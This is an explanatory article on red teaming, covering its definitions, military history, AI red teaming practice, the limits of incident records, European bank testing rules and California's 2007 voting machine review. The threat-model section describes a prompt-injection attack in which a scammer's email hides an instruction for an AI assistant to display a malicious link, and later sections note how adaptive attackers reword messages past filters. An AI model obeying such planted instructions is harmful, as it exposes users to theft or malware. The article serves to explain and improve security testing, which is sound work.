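# Red teaming: testing for weaknesses that past incidents have not revealed

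## What red teaming is

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission, the way a real adversary would, so that the owner learns of weaknesses before somebody exploits them. The system can be a computer network, a building, an election office or an AI model. The people who attack it are the red team. The *red team* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines them as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities". A weakness is any property of a system that would let an attack or a failure succeed, whether or not anyone has used it yet. An incident record, such as a database of breaches, contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so organisations use red teams to look for weaknesses that the record doesn't reveal.

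Under NIST's definition, the team should also demonstrate what works for the defenders, a requirement people tend to forget. The University at Albany's glossary (2019) is looser and covers any simulation of an adversary's decisions or behaviour, provided that somebody measures the output and uses it to improve defences. A discussion around a table in which one participant argues through what a terrorist group would do next easily fits that wording, but fits NIST's only on a broad reading. Security testers mostly use the narrower sense.

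### How it differs from other tests

Several other kinds of test look similar from outside. Take an online shop that accepts card payments and has a chatbot for customer service.

A vulnerability scan is a mostly automated check for known flaws. Software examines the shop's internet-facing machines and reports any known flaws it finds, so it misses flaws that nobody has catalogued. The PCI Security Standards Council, the card industry's standards body, requires a passing external scan at least once every three months. Its guide *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024) defines a pass as a report that lists no vulnerability ranked medium or high, and compares scanning to turning a doorknob to see if it is locked.

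In a penetration test, a tester tries to break in. For example, the tester finds an outdated login page on the shop's site, gets past it, and checks whether they can reach the stored card numbers. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) describes a scan as taking seconds or minutes per machine, and a penetration test as a manual process that can last days or weeks.

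A red team exercise also exploits weaknesses, but it starts from a particular attacker. According to the Center for Internet Security (CIS), the difference is that red teams imitate the methods of a specific adversary, or category of adversary, to see how the organisation would withstand them. The shop's red team might copy a criminal gang that telephones help desks. It would talk an employee into resetting a password, then work towards the payment system without warning the security staff, to see whether they notice. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* treats such exercises as an extension of penetration testing that includes deception by email and telephone and examines the organisation's ability to defend itself. The distinction is not sharp, and European financial law requires banks to undergo red team exercises under the name "threat-led penetration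 tests".

With a bug bounty, the shop makes a standing offer to pay outsiders who report weaknesses, such as a way to read another customer's orders. These outsiders choose what to examine and when. They don't have to imitate a particular attacker, and the shop learns little about whether its own staff would notice an intruder.

An AI safety benchmark is a set of inputs with a scoring rule, which testers run on one model after another. AdvBench, from 2023, contains 500 strings meant to test whether a model violates its safety constraints. The shop could run them all on its chatbot and compare the score with a rival's. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the work of Microsoft's AI red team. They say the main advantage of benchmarks is this ease of comparison, but that red teaming is a different activity. Benchmarks measure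 harms that somebody has already defined, whereas red teaming takes far more human effort and can find new kinds of harm, or harms specific to one setting. If the shop's chatbot can issue refunds, a general list of forbidden topics will probably miss the most expensive mistake the chatbot could make.

### From war games to language models

The term "red team" comes from the military. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates its formal use in the US armed forces to the 1960s, when a red side modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a blue side represented the United States. Pendleton, Gupta and Majumdar, in *Red Teaming is a Critical Thinking Exercise*, trace the colours to Kriegsspiel, a table-top game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, though they rely on popular histories. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) repeats a suggestion by the writer Micah Zenko that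 the idea began with the Catholic Church in the thirteenth century, when it appointed a devil's advocate to question candidates for sainthood. These are early forms of arguing the other side's case, which red teams did before they began breaking into computers.

The landmark there is Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise that the US Department of Defense held in June 1997. Hackers from the National Security Agency (NSA) played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to pressure Washington into changing its policies. Hack Curio's *They now know that the horse is out of the barn* recounts that senior officials had authorised the team to infiltrate military networks and simulate attacks on civilian infrastructure, and that much of the department knew nothing about it. The team used off-the-shelf equipment and tools that anyone could find on the internet. Martelle's (2018) *Eligible Receiver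 97*, which draws on declassified documents, reports that the team got far enough into the department's networks to seriously degrade military command and control. The exercise also had a physical part, in which participants playing North Korean special forces hijacked a ship at sea.

Keith Abernethy, who chose the red team's targets, said afterwards that the defenders were on the run by the third day and that the attackers had used only about 30% of what they could have. He was assessing his own side, and censors have blacked out much of the surviving record. The briefing slides of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff are stronger evidence. Their key observations include little capability to detect or assess cyber attacks and no structure to coordinate the Pentagon's defence. Past incident reports could hardly have established the first point, because undetected attacks are not reported. Months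 later, a real intrusion, which investigators named Solar Sunrise, exposed the same inadequate response. In December 1998 the Pentagon created its first joint cyber command, a forerunner of today's US Cyber Command.

Pendleton and colleagues describe the commercial "tiger teams" that organisations hired in the 1990s to attack their own security. By 2008 the payment card industry had published guidance on penetration testing. In 2018 the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published TIBER-EU, a common framework for red teaming banks and other financial infrastructure. Twenty European countries have since adopted it.

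*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended red teaming AI systems when, by its account, systematic stress-testing of real-world AI had only just begun. Microsoft set up its AI red team the same year, at first to look for conventional security flaws and for inputs that fool classifiers. Two widely cited papers extended red teaming to language models in 2022. Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI developer Anthropic, had people converse with models and try to draw harmful replies out of them. Perez and colleagues, at DeepMind, had one language model write the test questions for another. Both the human and the automated method were called red teaming, which probably explains some of the later confusion about the term.

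### Attackers, defenders and the few who know

Opposite the red team stands the blue team, the people who defend the system. A neutral white team may referee. In NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* the defenders hold out over a significant period, in realistic working conditions, under rules that the white team helps to set and monitor. (Confusingly, "blue team" has a second meaning in the same entry: specialists who check a customer's network for weaknesses and advise on repairs, often before a red team arrives.)

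If the defenders know that an attack is coming, the exercise no longer measures whether they would have noticed it. Somebody inside the organisation still has to know, or the exercise could cause real damage. In the TIBER-EU framework, this is the job of a control team. The European Central Bank's *What is TIBER-EU?* explains that the team's members are the only people in the bank who know about the test. A separate threat intelligence provider studies who might plausibly attack the bank, the red team testers carry out the attack, and a team at the supervising authority checks that everyone follows the framework. The test is meant to show the bank where it is strong and where it is weak, and it has no pass or fail result.

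Under the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), the control team should be as small as possible, keep the test secret, and hold the attackers to what the two sides agreed. If the blue team detects the intrusion, it will probably treat it as real and raise the alarm. The control team should mostly let this happen, since the bank is also testing the blue team's reaction. When the consequences would be serious, for example if the blue team is about to shut down critical servers or somebody has filed a police report, the control team pauses the test and reveals as little as it can. A bank that tips off its blue team may lose the certificate for the exercise.

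Tests of language models often have no blue team in this sense. The only defences being tested are the model's training and any filters around it. Such a test can show whether these safeguards hold, but not whether anyone at the company would notice an attacker trying to get past them.

### Threat model, scope and attack surface

A red team has to decide whom it is pretending to be. Its threat model states who might attack, what they want, what they can do and which harms count. Bullwinkel and colleagues break theirs into the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness that makes the attack possible and the impact. In their example, the system is an AI assistant that summarises a user's email. The actor is a scammer, whose method is to send the user a message containing a hidden instruction for the assistant to display a malicious link. The weakness is that language models often struggle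 to tell the system's own instructions from text they are only supposed to process. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware.

The attack surface is every point at which an attacker could put something into the system or take something out. For the email assistant, it includes the box where the user types, every incoming message and the links on display. The scope is narrower, covering only the systems the red team may attack, the methods it may use and the times when it may do so. If the scope covers only the typing box, the scammer's route is part of the attack surface but is not tested, and it is still open even if every attack in the test fails. Such gaps are common in practice. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that most AI exercises examine a single model in isolation from the services it will exchange data with.

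A fixed test set is a list of prewritten attacks that testers run unchanged against every system. An adaptive attack changes depending on how the particular defence responds. If the email assistant has a filter for a well-known phrase, a tester using a fixed list with that phrase records a block and moves on to the next item, while an adaptive attacker sees the block and rewords the message.

An automated program can work through a list of tests, or it can revise its attack after each refusal. Some programs fall between the two, writing new test questions without looking at the replies. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes a test generator, ASTRAL, that brought out substantially more unsafe behaviour than static test suites did. New questions are an improvement on old ones, but they count as adaptive only if the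 target's earlier answers shape them.

### What "AI red teaming" covers

The meaning of "red teaming" is fairly settled in computer security but not in AI, where *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports no consensus on scope, structure or the criteria for judging results. *Organization Matters* (2025) applies the term to searches for security holes, audits for discriminatory results and searches for harmful outputs. *Reality Check* (2025) sorts the practice by who or what does it: skilled professionals, members of the public under controlled conditions, or software that generates adversarial prompts. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) lists AdvBench, the 500 strings from the shop example, among the major red teaming datasets. By that usage, an engineer who downloads the list and runs it overnight has red teamed the model, though Microsoft would call this running a benchmark.

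Researchers disagree even about whether red teaming needs an adversary. *STAR* (2024) accepts any method that probes a system adversarially, which it distinguishes from innocuous use. Microsoft's team also plays users who mean no harm. In one operation, its members posed as users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. In another, they asked an image generator for scenes with a secretary and a boss without stating their genders, ran each prompt 50 times and recorded whom it drew. Bullwinkel and colleagues defend the practice by arguing that harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user stumbles on it than when someone has worked to extract it. That is a good reason to run the test, but less clearly a reason to call it red teaming. CSET finds a similarly blurred line between red teaming and capability elicitation, which tests what a model can do.

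Pendleton and colleagues think that AI red teaming has drifted too far from the original practice. They argue that much of it is testing that existing security frameworks could structure and automate, and that it focuses too much on the model's behaviour and too little on the wider system. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) also calls the term too broad and partly blames automated methods for blurring the line between red teaming and benchmarking. The case for using the term broadly is mostly practical. People cannot try every topic by hand, and Microsoft's own team relies heavily on software to test more of them. This supports automation, which can include attackers that adapt, but it does little to justify calling a fixed list of tests a red team, because a list does not emulate an adversary.

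The label "red teaming" matters because readers draw conclusions from it. Suppose a developer announces that it red teamed a model and 2% of attacks succeeded. If the attacks were AdvBench's 500 strings, then ten of them worked. Anyone can run the same strings on a competitor's model and compare, but the figure reveals little about an attacker who writes new ones. If the attacks came from specialists who spent three weeks on the finished product, the 2% depends on how many attempts they made and how they counted them, so it is hard to compare with other results. Their findings may still be much more alarming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* proposes questions for future exercises that would resolve much of this ambiguity, including what exactly the testers examined, under which threat model and with what automated help.

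Whichever sense of red teaming a developer means, one successful attack proves that a weakness exists, at least under the conditions of the test, even if many other attacks fail. Failed attacks prove only that those people did not succeed in those attempts, with the access and time they had, and the next attempt may work. Failures can still be evidence of security, and how strong that evidence is depends on how many attempts there were and how likely each was to find the weakness if it existed. CSET warns that the public often takes a promise to "red-team this AI model for safety" as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards, when red teaming is an attempt to measure security and does not by itself improve it.

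## What incident records show and leave out

The first step in planning a test is to read the record of past incidents. This takes little effort, and the record lists attacks that real people have carried out, so nobody has to argue about whether they are realistic. Gaps in the record are harder to interpret. If a bank finds no case in which a caller talked its help desk into resetting somebody else's password, the help desk may be careful, or nobody may have tried.

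### From a weakness to an entry

A weakness gets into an incident record only if somebody attacks it, the attack works, and somebody notices and reports it. The expected number of entries a year is the number of attempts that year multiplied by the chance that an attempt works, the chance that a successful attack is noticed, and the chance that a noticed attack is reported.

Imagine that the bank's help desk is in fact very easy to fool. Criminals try it once a century on average, or 0.01 times a year. They succeed 90% of the time, the bank notices half of the successes, and it reports half of those it notices. These numbers are only illustrative, but they give an expected rate of recorded incidents of

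0.01 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00225 a year,

or one about every 444 years. If incidents arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of five years without a record is e^(−5 × 0.00225), which is about 99%. The help desk fails nearly every time somebody tries it, and the bank's record is nearly always empty.

A good help desk would produce almost the same record. In the table, the chances of noticing and reporting stay at one half while the other two numbers change.

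| | Attempts a year | Chance that an attempt works | Recorded incidents a year | Chance of an empty five-year record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak help desk, few attempts | 0.01 | 90% | 0.00225 | 98.9% |
| Strong help desk, few attempts | 0.01 | 1% | 0.000025 | 99.99% |
| Weak help desk, many attempts | 5 | 90% | 1.125 | 0.4% |

A manager might start out thinking the help desk is equally likely to be weak or strong. At the low rate of attack, five years without a recorded incident should lower the probability that it is weak only from 50% to 49.7%. If criminals called five times a year, the same record should lower it to below 1%. An empty record can therefore be good evidence of security only where attacks are frequent and the owner would probably hear about the successful ones.

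A red team changes this calculation because it makes the attempts itself, knows when it has succeeded, and has agreed to report what it found. This leaves only the chance that an attack works, which is the number the bank wanted. That number depends on the red team's skills, which may not match a criminal's.

Pooling records across organisations also helps. If a thousand banks had the same weak help desk, they would suffer about nine successful attacks a year between them and record two or three. No single bank would have much reason to worry, but someone reading all their reports would have an 89% chance of seeing at least one case within a year.

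### Why a long quiet record can mislead

The calculation assumes that the rates stay the same. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993), a survey of cash machine fraud, gives several examples of rates changing.

One large British bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without tying it to the account number. Criminals took fifteen years to work out how to exploit this. Until then the bank could have pointed to a clean history, even though the weakness had been there from the beginning. Organised criminals in many countries ignored cash machines for years, and losses stayed low until they took an interest. When that happens, a bank moves from the top row of the table to the bottom one without having changed anything.

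An accurate incident record can stop reflecting current risk when the system changes. One bank required two people to handle unissued cards and PINs, and its losses from theft were low. Then a protégé of the deputy managing director sent a circular abolishing the procedure to save money, and losses rose tenfold. Managers in the affected departments kept quiet to protect their careers.

Anyone planning a test needs to know what has changed during the years with few or no recorded incidents, such as a new supplier, a staff cut or a new way for thieves to make money from the target.

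### How the main records are gathered

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects accounts from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew of things that went wrong or nearly did. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total at over 2.3 million reports since 1976, and the system now receives more than 10,000 in a typical month. Because ASRS accepts near misses, people can report a hazard before it hurts anyone. Reporting is voluntary, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rewards it with limited immunity. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days avoids a fine or a suspended licence if there was no crime or accident and the pilot had no violation in the previous five years.

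The mix of reports depends on who has a reason to file them. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports received in February 2026, while controllers sent 266. The difference probably has more to do with the size of each group and what its members gain from reporting than with who makes more mistakes. NASA's analysts then select which reports enter the database. According to FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% do, and NASA forwards any reports that involve accidents or crimes to other agencies.

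NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify the voluntary aviation safety reports it collects. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from flight recorder data. It considers the reports potentially very effective for identifying hazards, but advises against using them to work out distributions or trends. The US National Academies explain that a sample supports conclusions about a whole population when its members were selected with known probabilities, whereas people who volunteer reports select themselves.

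Breach databases rely on legally required reports instead of volunteers. The non-profit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse collects the notices that organisations file with US government agencies after losing personal data. On 25 November 2026, its *Data Breaches* listed 106,453 notices, grouped into 40,116 separate breaches. Coverage varies with the law. Its *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) finds that 36 states require a report to a state agency and only 21 publish what they receive. Many breaches never appear because they affect too few people. Its *Data Breach Chronology FAQ* warns readers not to treat the data as a complete and accurate picture of US breaches.

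An incident record with a size threshold can leave out most incidents. HIPAA Journal's *Healthcare Data Breach Statistics* lists 7,670 large breaches, those affecting at least 500 people, reported to the US health department between October 2009 and April 2026. In 2024 there were 74,299 breaches affecting fewer than 500 people. Most of these smaller breaches are mistakes, such as a fax sent to the wrong person, but some are hacks. An attacker who took 400 records from each of many clinics would stay below the threshold every time.

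Better security can also make an organisation look worse. A 2017 study used the health department's records to argue that larger hospitals face a higher risk of breaches. *Researchers Question Previous Health Data Breach Study*, by the blogger Dissent (2017), reports on a letter in which three Vanderbilt University researchers objected that the study neglected biases in how hospitals collect and report the data. Chief Healthcare Executive's *JAMA Debate Highlights Need for Better Data Breach Stats* explains that a hospital can report only what it detects, and large hospitals tend to have better detection. Montefiore Medical Center in New York had reported four breaches, but its data were not necessarily less safe than those of a small hospital that had reported none. Large hospitals also have more staff who can lose laptops, so the study's claim may be partly right, but the records alone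 cannot show how much of the difference is due to higher risk and how much to better detection.

Breach notices seldom explain how the attacker got in, which is the more serious problem for a red team. In its report on 2025, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found a specific method, such as phishing or ransomware, in only 17% of the breaches for which it had the notification letter. Breaches are also often reported in a later year. Only 27% of those reported in 2025 had definitely happened that year, and 46% had no known date. In the first half of 2026, the organisation could not determine the cause of a third of breaches, up from 22.6% in 2022. A separate count by the Identity Theft Resource Center, covered in Insurance Journal's *ITRC* (2026), found a record 3,322 US data compromises in 2025, and only 30% of the companies gave details. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counted 3,892 breaches first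 reported that year, so the total also varies by source.

The largest breach of early 2026 shows how uncertain victim counts can be. Attackers broke into Canvas, a learning platform that its owner, Instructure, says serves more than 30 million users at over 8,000 institutions. The breach led to fifteen public filings. Two gave victim counts, totaling about 18,400 people, and a third repeated the attackers' claim of 275 million users. That claim is unverified and about nine times the company's user figure, yet it makes up roughly 80% of all the people counted as affected by US breaches in that half-year. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse points this out itself. Its headline total is 343 million people with the claim and 68 million without it.

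Catalogues of exploited software flaws are more useful for choosing technical attacks, because each entry identifies a particular flaw. The best known is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It had 311 entries at its launch in November 2021, according to UZCERT's *CISA KEV Catalog Expands*, and 1,590 on 10 May 2026, according to *Vulnerabilities & Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. *KEV Analysis* lists three requirements for entry: an identifier in the public CVE list of flaws, evidence of active exploitation, and clear guidance on how to fix the problem. The third requirement excludes flaws that attackers are using but nobody knows how to fix. CISA's description, reposted in Cal Poly's *US CERT Current Activity*, limits the catalogue to known flaws that carry significant risk to the federal government's networks.

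A flaw's absence from CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities is weak evidence that it is harmless. The security company Cyble reports that CISA added 60 to 70 older flaws in each of 2023 and 2024, and more in 2025. Organisations that had left those flaws unfixed because they were not listed were running a risk they did not know about. Other catalogues differ greatly in size. A comparison by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 1,313 entries from the Shadowserver Foundation, which watches decoy machines around the world, and 2,893 from a service named Previdian. GCVE's *KEV catalogs* lists 32 from the EU's cybersecurity agency. The totals differ because the organisations have different sensors and standards of evidence, so they are a poor measure of how many flaws attackers exploit.

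The main records of AI incidents start from published reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, describes how the AI Incident Database groups public reports of the same event into one incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's monitor clusters news stories, and includes hazards as well as incidents. A failure is therefore usually recorded only if a journalist or somebody else publishes it. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) draws on work by Allaham and colleagues to argue that AI incident databases rely mostly on English-language news, and so miss harms to marginalised or remote communities. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Yoruba to people in a small town, the story may never reach either collection. Some victims cannot report anything because they do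 not know that software made the decision that harmed them.

News stories also don't record how often a system worked safely. If one chatbot has fifty reported failures and another has five, the first may just have ten times as many users. Kumar and colleagues note that security and aviation databases come with similar warnings: users of the VERIS Community Database of breaches are warned that legal requirements skew its sources, and NASA says its reports cannot show the total frequency of an event or a stable trend. A red team can start from an attack in any of these records, but should not use the number of entries to estimate how likely that attack is.

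### What happened when designers had no record

Anderson's survey is the classic argument for starting with incident records despite their many faults. It shows what experts prepared for when they had almost no public information about real attacks.

In 1992, British bank customers went to court to recover money from cash machine withdrawals they said they had not made. Anderson (2015), in *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail*, recalls that 2,000 people were suing 13 banks for £2 million. He was the customers' expert. For his 1993 paper, he interviewed former bank employees and criminals, analysed victims' statements, searched the literature and drew on his experience of designing cryptographic equipment for the financial sector.

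Anderson found that most real thefts were much simpler than the attacks the industry had prepared for. It had assumed that thieves would have the skills of a government signals agency, and had built its products to keep PINs and cryptographic keys secret from them. A clerk in Hastings issued himself an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. Two men in Winchester watched people type their PINs and picked up discarded receipts, on which the bank had printed the full account number. Thieves also stole cards from the post, which accounted for an estimated 30% of UK payment card losses. The encryption equipment had many technical weaknesses, but only two of the cases he collected under that heading had led to losses, and he thought both could just as easily count as implementation mistakes.

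In "Why Cryptosystems Fail", Ross Anderson concluded that the designers of cash machine security had concentrated on what could happen instead of what was likely to. They had also assumed that banks would have the expertise to install the equipment properly, or the sense to hire somebody who did. One small institution gave all its customers the same PIN through a programming error, and nobody noticed for some time because the rules for handling PINs were so strict that no employee ever saw any but his own.

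Specialists got this badly wrong because companies had hired cryptographers from government, who brought military assumptions with them, and because governments kept their own failures secret. The banks could have supplied the missing evidence, but British banks told customers who complained that they were lying or mistaken, or that a relative had robbed them. There was no central record of complaints, so nobody could study the pattern of fraud. In June 1992 a minister claimed that errors affected at most two of the three million cash-machine transactions made each day. Under pressure from the court case, this figure was raised in stages to one in 34,000. Anderson's guess was one in 10,000, which is 150 times the minister's figure.

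Banks misread the complaints they did receive. They reasoned that a computer fault would produce false withdrawals all over the country, so when disputed withdrawals happened near the customer's home, they blamed the customer. But a thief on the staff of the local branch would also use machines nearby, so thefts by employees made the banks more confident in their systems. In the Hastings case, the bank harassed the victim, and the truth came out only because the clerk confessed.

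Anderson's survey is convincing evidence that simple fraud was common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated fraud was rare. He was working for one side in a lawsuit, and he learned about fraud from people who had noticed it or committed it. An expert who stole keys and covered his tracks would be less likely to appear in the survey than a clerk with a spare card. A senior NSA scientist gave Anderson some support, telling a workshop in Cambridge that the vast majority of security failures occur in the details of implementation. However, the NSA's threat profiles were classified, so outsiders could not check them.

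A public record would not have been enough by itself either. The fraud using discarded receipts had already happened, and been reported, at a bank in New York several years before Winchester. Yet the English bank hit hardest did not stop printing full account numbers until mid-1992, after Anderson had repeated the fraud on television. Someone has to read the record and ask whether the same attack would work on their own systems, and a red team can find out by trying it.

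### Aviation, and an opponent who chooses

Anderson argued that security should learn from failures the way aviation does. When an airliner crashes, he wrote, investigators from many organisations examine it, journalists and politicians read the findings, and flying instructors pass them on. He credited this process with reducing the risk of dying on a flight to about one in a million.

Even airlines had to learn to share reports of near misses. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Investigators found that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning those at other airlines. NASA began operating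 the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976 to fill this gap. Reports to ASRS later contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars crews from distractions at critical stages of a flight. NASA has also sent more than 8,150 safety alerts to organisations able to act on them. It acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

Learning from past incidents works well in aviation for several reasons. Crashes are very hard to hide. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft along the same routes, so one crew's mistake is a good guide to what another might do. Most importantly, hazards such as mountains don't change in response to safety measures. Once airlines know about a confusing approach, they can correct the chart without causing the danger to appear somewhere else.

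If banks fix the weakness that appears most often in their records, thieves have a reason to look for one that does not appear at all, so the records become a worse guide once the banks have acted on them. Thieves also prefer the bank with the weakest controls, so an industry average may be a poor description of the one they pick. They try to avoid notice, and they learn from each other. One of the Winchester men wrote an account of his methods that seems to have circulated in British prisons.

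Aviation's voluntary reports are little help against deliberate attackers such as hijackers. Confidential reporting depends on people admitting honest mistakes, and it offers them immunity if they file within ten days. NASA's *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* says that such systems usually have to exclude crimes and intentional unsafe acts from protection, so attackers have little reason to report.

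Past attacks are still worth testing for, since criminals reuse what works. In 1988, American thieves built a vending machine that copied the cards and PINs of its customers, and by 1992 others were doing much the same from a market stall in High Wycombe. But the attacks that Anderson had found to be rare remained possible. In February 2003, ten years after his survey, he announced a new family of attacks on the equipment that commonly protected cash-machine PINs, in an email that Cryptome (2003) published. The same month, Mike Bond and Piotr Zielinski described a technical attack that could raise a thief's haul from $7,200 to $2.1 million. A bank that had spent the decade defending only against dishonest clerks and stolen post would have had no reason to look for these attacks.

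## Choosing which attacks to simulate

No red team has time to try every attack, so somebody has to choose a few. Suppose a bank wants to test its payment system. It can find out how gangs have robbed similar banks and have the red team repeat their methods. It can work from the system's design, listing what has to be true for payments to be safe, such as that no employee can both create and approve a transfer, and have the red team try to make each statement false. Or it can let skilled testers explore the system and follow up whatever looks odd.

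Copying known attackers reveals the weaknesses that criminals are most likely to use soon. Managers also find the results hard to dismiss, since somebody has already suffered the same attack. But the test then has the same gaps as the incident record, because nobody can copy an attack that went unnoticed or has not happened yet.

Testers who work from the design can find weaknesses that nobody has used, because an assumption can be false for years before anyone takes advantage of it. They miss assumptions that nobody wrote down. The design also doesn't show which attacks are likely, which is why the cash machine designers in Anderson's survey prepared for code-breakers while clerks were issuing themselves spare cards.

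Exploration is the best way to discover an assumption that nobody knew they were making. But the results depend heavily on who is exploring, and if the testers find nothing, it is hard to say what they covered. Most exercises mix the three methods, in proportions that vary widely.

### Copying attackers: the rules for European banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected financial firms to undergo a threat-led penetration test, which copies known attackers, at least once every three years. The European Central Bank (ECB) is responsible for these tests at the significant banks it supervises, and in November 2025 it issued a guide adopting the TIBER-EU framework for them, as Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025) reports. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which came into force in July 2025, sets out the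 detailed requirements. By default, these cover systemically important banks, the largest payment firms and insurers, and the main trading venues. The authority in charge can exempt a firm whose risks do not justify a test.

A test begins when the authority notifies the bank, which then has six months to settle the scope. The bank lists its most critical functions, such as taking deposits, and the systems behind them. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) suggests a maximum of ten functions. For each system, the control team sets at least one "flag", an objective for the testers, such as becoming able to alter payment records. Testers may enter through any part of the bank's IT, so they can get in through a forgotten server even if it has no flag.

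Next, an outside threat intelligence firm spends about four weeks studying the bank and its likely attackers. It looks for what an attacker could learn from outside, including leaked passwords, web addresses that could pass for the bank's own, and employees' posts about their work. It also asks the bank for examples of recent attacks. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025), the firm then ranks specific attackers by their intent and capability, gives evidence that each would target this bank, and explains why it left others out.

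The guidance illustrates the reasoning with an invented group, APTXX, which works for a hostile government. APTXX had disrupted infrastructure in Europe but had not attacked the financial sector until it hit a neighbouring country's central payment processor, causing a two-week outage. The intelligence firm concludes that the group will look for a way into other European payment institutions. This scenario extends past incidents only by moving a known attacker to a new victim.

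The firm then uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used, to work out which methods each attacker would use. It turns the results into a longlist of scenarios, normally at least six, which together must threaten every function in the scope. The head of the control team picks at least three, after hearing from the intelligence firm, the authority's test managers and the red team, who judge what is feasible. The scenarios must include one that interrupts a service, one that corrupts data and one that exposes confidential information.

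The chosen scenarios don't have to cover every function, so a function can be within the scope of a test and never be attacked. Readers therefore need to see the scenarios as well as the scope to know what a clean result means for the bank's mortgage business, for example. The red team turns the scenarios into a plan and attacks for at least twelve weeks. It can change its methods during the test, but any change to the plan needs approval.

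The rules also allow a bank to simulate an attack without precedent, but in no more than one scenario. The European Commission allows this "non-threat-led" scenario to rest on a "forward-looking and potentially fictive threat". The ECB calls it scenario X and says it can use methods that nobody has seen yet but experts expect. If the bank has not chosen a scenario X in advance, the control team, the testers and the authority's test manager can agree to convert one of the other scenarios during the attack. Scenario X is optional, so a bank can comply with the rules while basing all its scenarios on known attackers.

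The ECB says the other scenarios should not use historical data alone, and expects the intelligence firm to consider what each attacker will do next. Red teams can also combine techniques from several groups. But every forecast still starts from an attacker that somebody has already identified. The best-documented methods are probably those that victims detected, so a test built from them may overstate how well the blue team detects intruders.

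There is a good case for the limit. The tests run on live systems and take months to prepare, and a consultant could invent any number of threats. Without a limit, a bank could use its test on an exotic attack and never learn that its help desk gives out passwords. But one optional scenario every three years leaves little room to test attacks that have not happened before.

### Working from assumptions: California's voting machines

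When California reviewed its electronic voting machines in 2007, it had very few recorded attacks to imitate. Defenders of the machines could say that nobody had ever shown tampering with one in an election. Dan Wallach, a computer scientist who worked on the review, later replied on the blog Freedom to Tinker that this lack of evidence was meaningless. He thought it more important that poor security had made votes cheaper to manipulate than ever.

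Debra Bowen, California's secretary of state and chief election officer, commissioned the review from the University of California. The review's red teams examined three voting systems, made by Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. According to UC Santa Barbara, 43 of the state's 58 counties used these systems, which served 9 million of the state's 15.7 million registered voters.

The most disputed decision was how to treat the precautions that counties take around their machines, such as locked storerooms, seals and rules that two people must be present. Bishop (2007) explains in *Overview of Red Team Reports* that the red teams were to attack "without making assumptions about compensating controls or procedural mitigation measures", so they could not count on any of these precautions working. The threat model covered insiders with physical access to everything and outsiders with limited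 access, such as voters and poll workers. It also assumed that attackers knew every detail of the system.

Under these conditions, the red teams showed that they could compromise all three systems. The team that attacked Sequoia's system had only four weeks. Vigna, Kemmerer and colleagues report in *Security Evaluation of the Sequoia Voting System* that they easily got past the seals the company's representatives had fitted, and reached other sensitive parts by undoing a few screws. They wrote malicious software for the touchscreen machine that could recognise the routine pre-election accuracy test, count correctly during it, and change votes on election day. They carried out seven complete attack scenarios and described an untested eighth. None of the eight required the source code.

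Several of the attacks worked because people were wrong about the machine's design. According to the documentation, the machine's software was in permanent memory, but it was on a card that an attacker could overwrite. Company representatives described one of the machine's counters as tamper-proof, but the team found a built-in command for setting it. In October 2006, consultants for Alameda County had found some of the same weaknesses and still called the system "inherently secure", partly on the grounds that outsiders could not obtain and study its proprietary operating system. Vigna and colleagues extracted the software from the machine and found that the operating system's simple structure made their attack easier to write.

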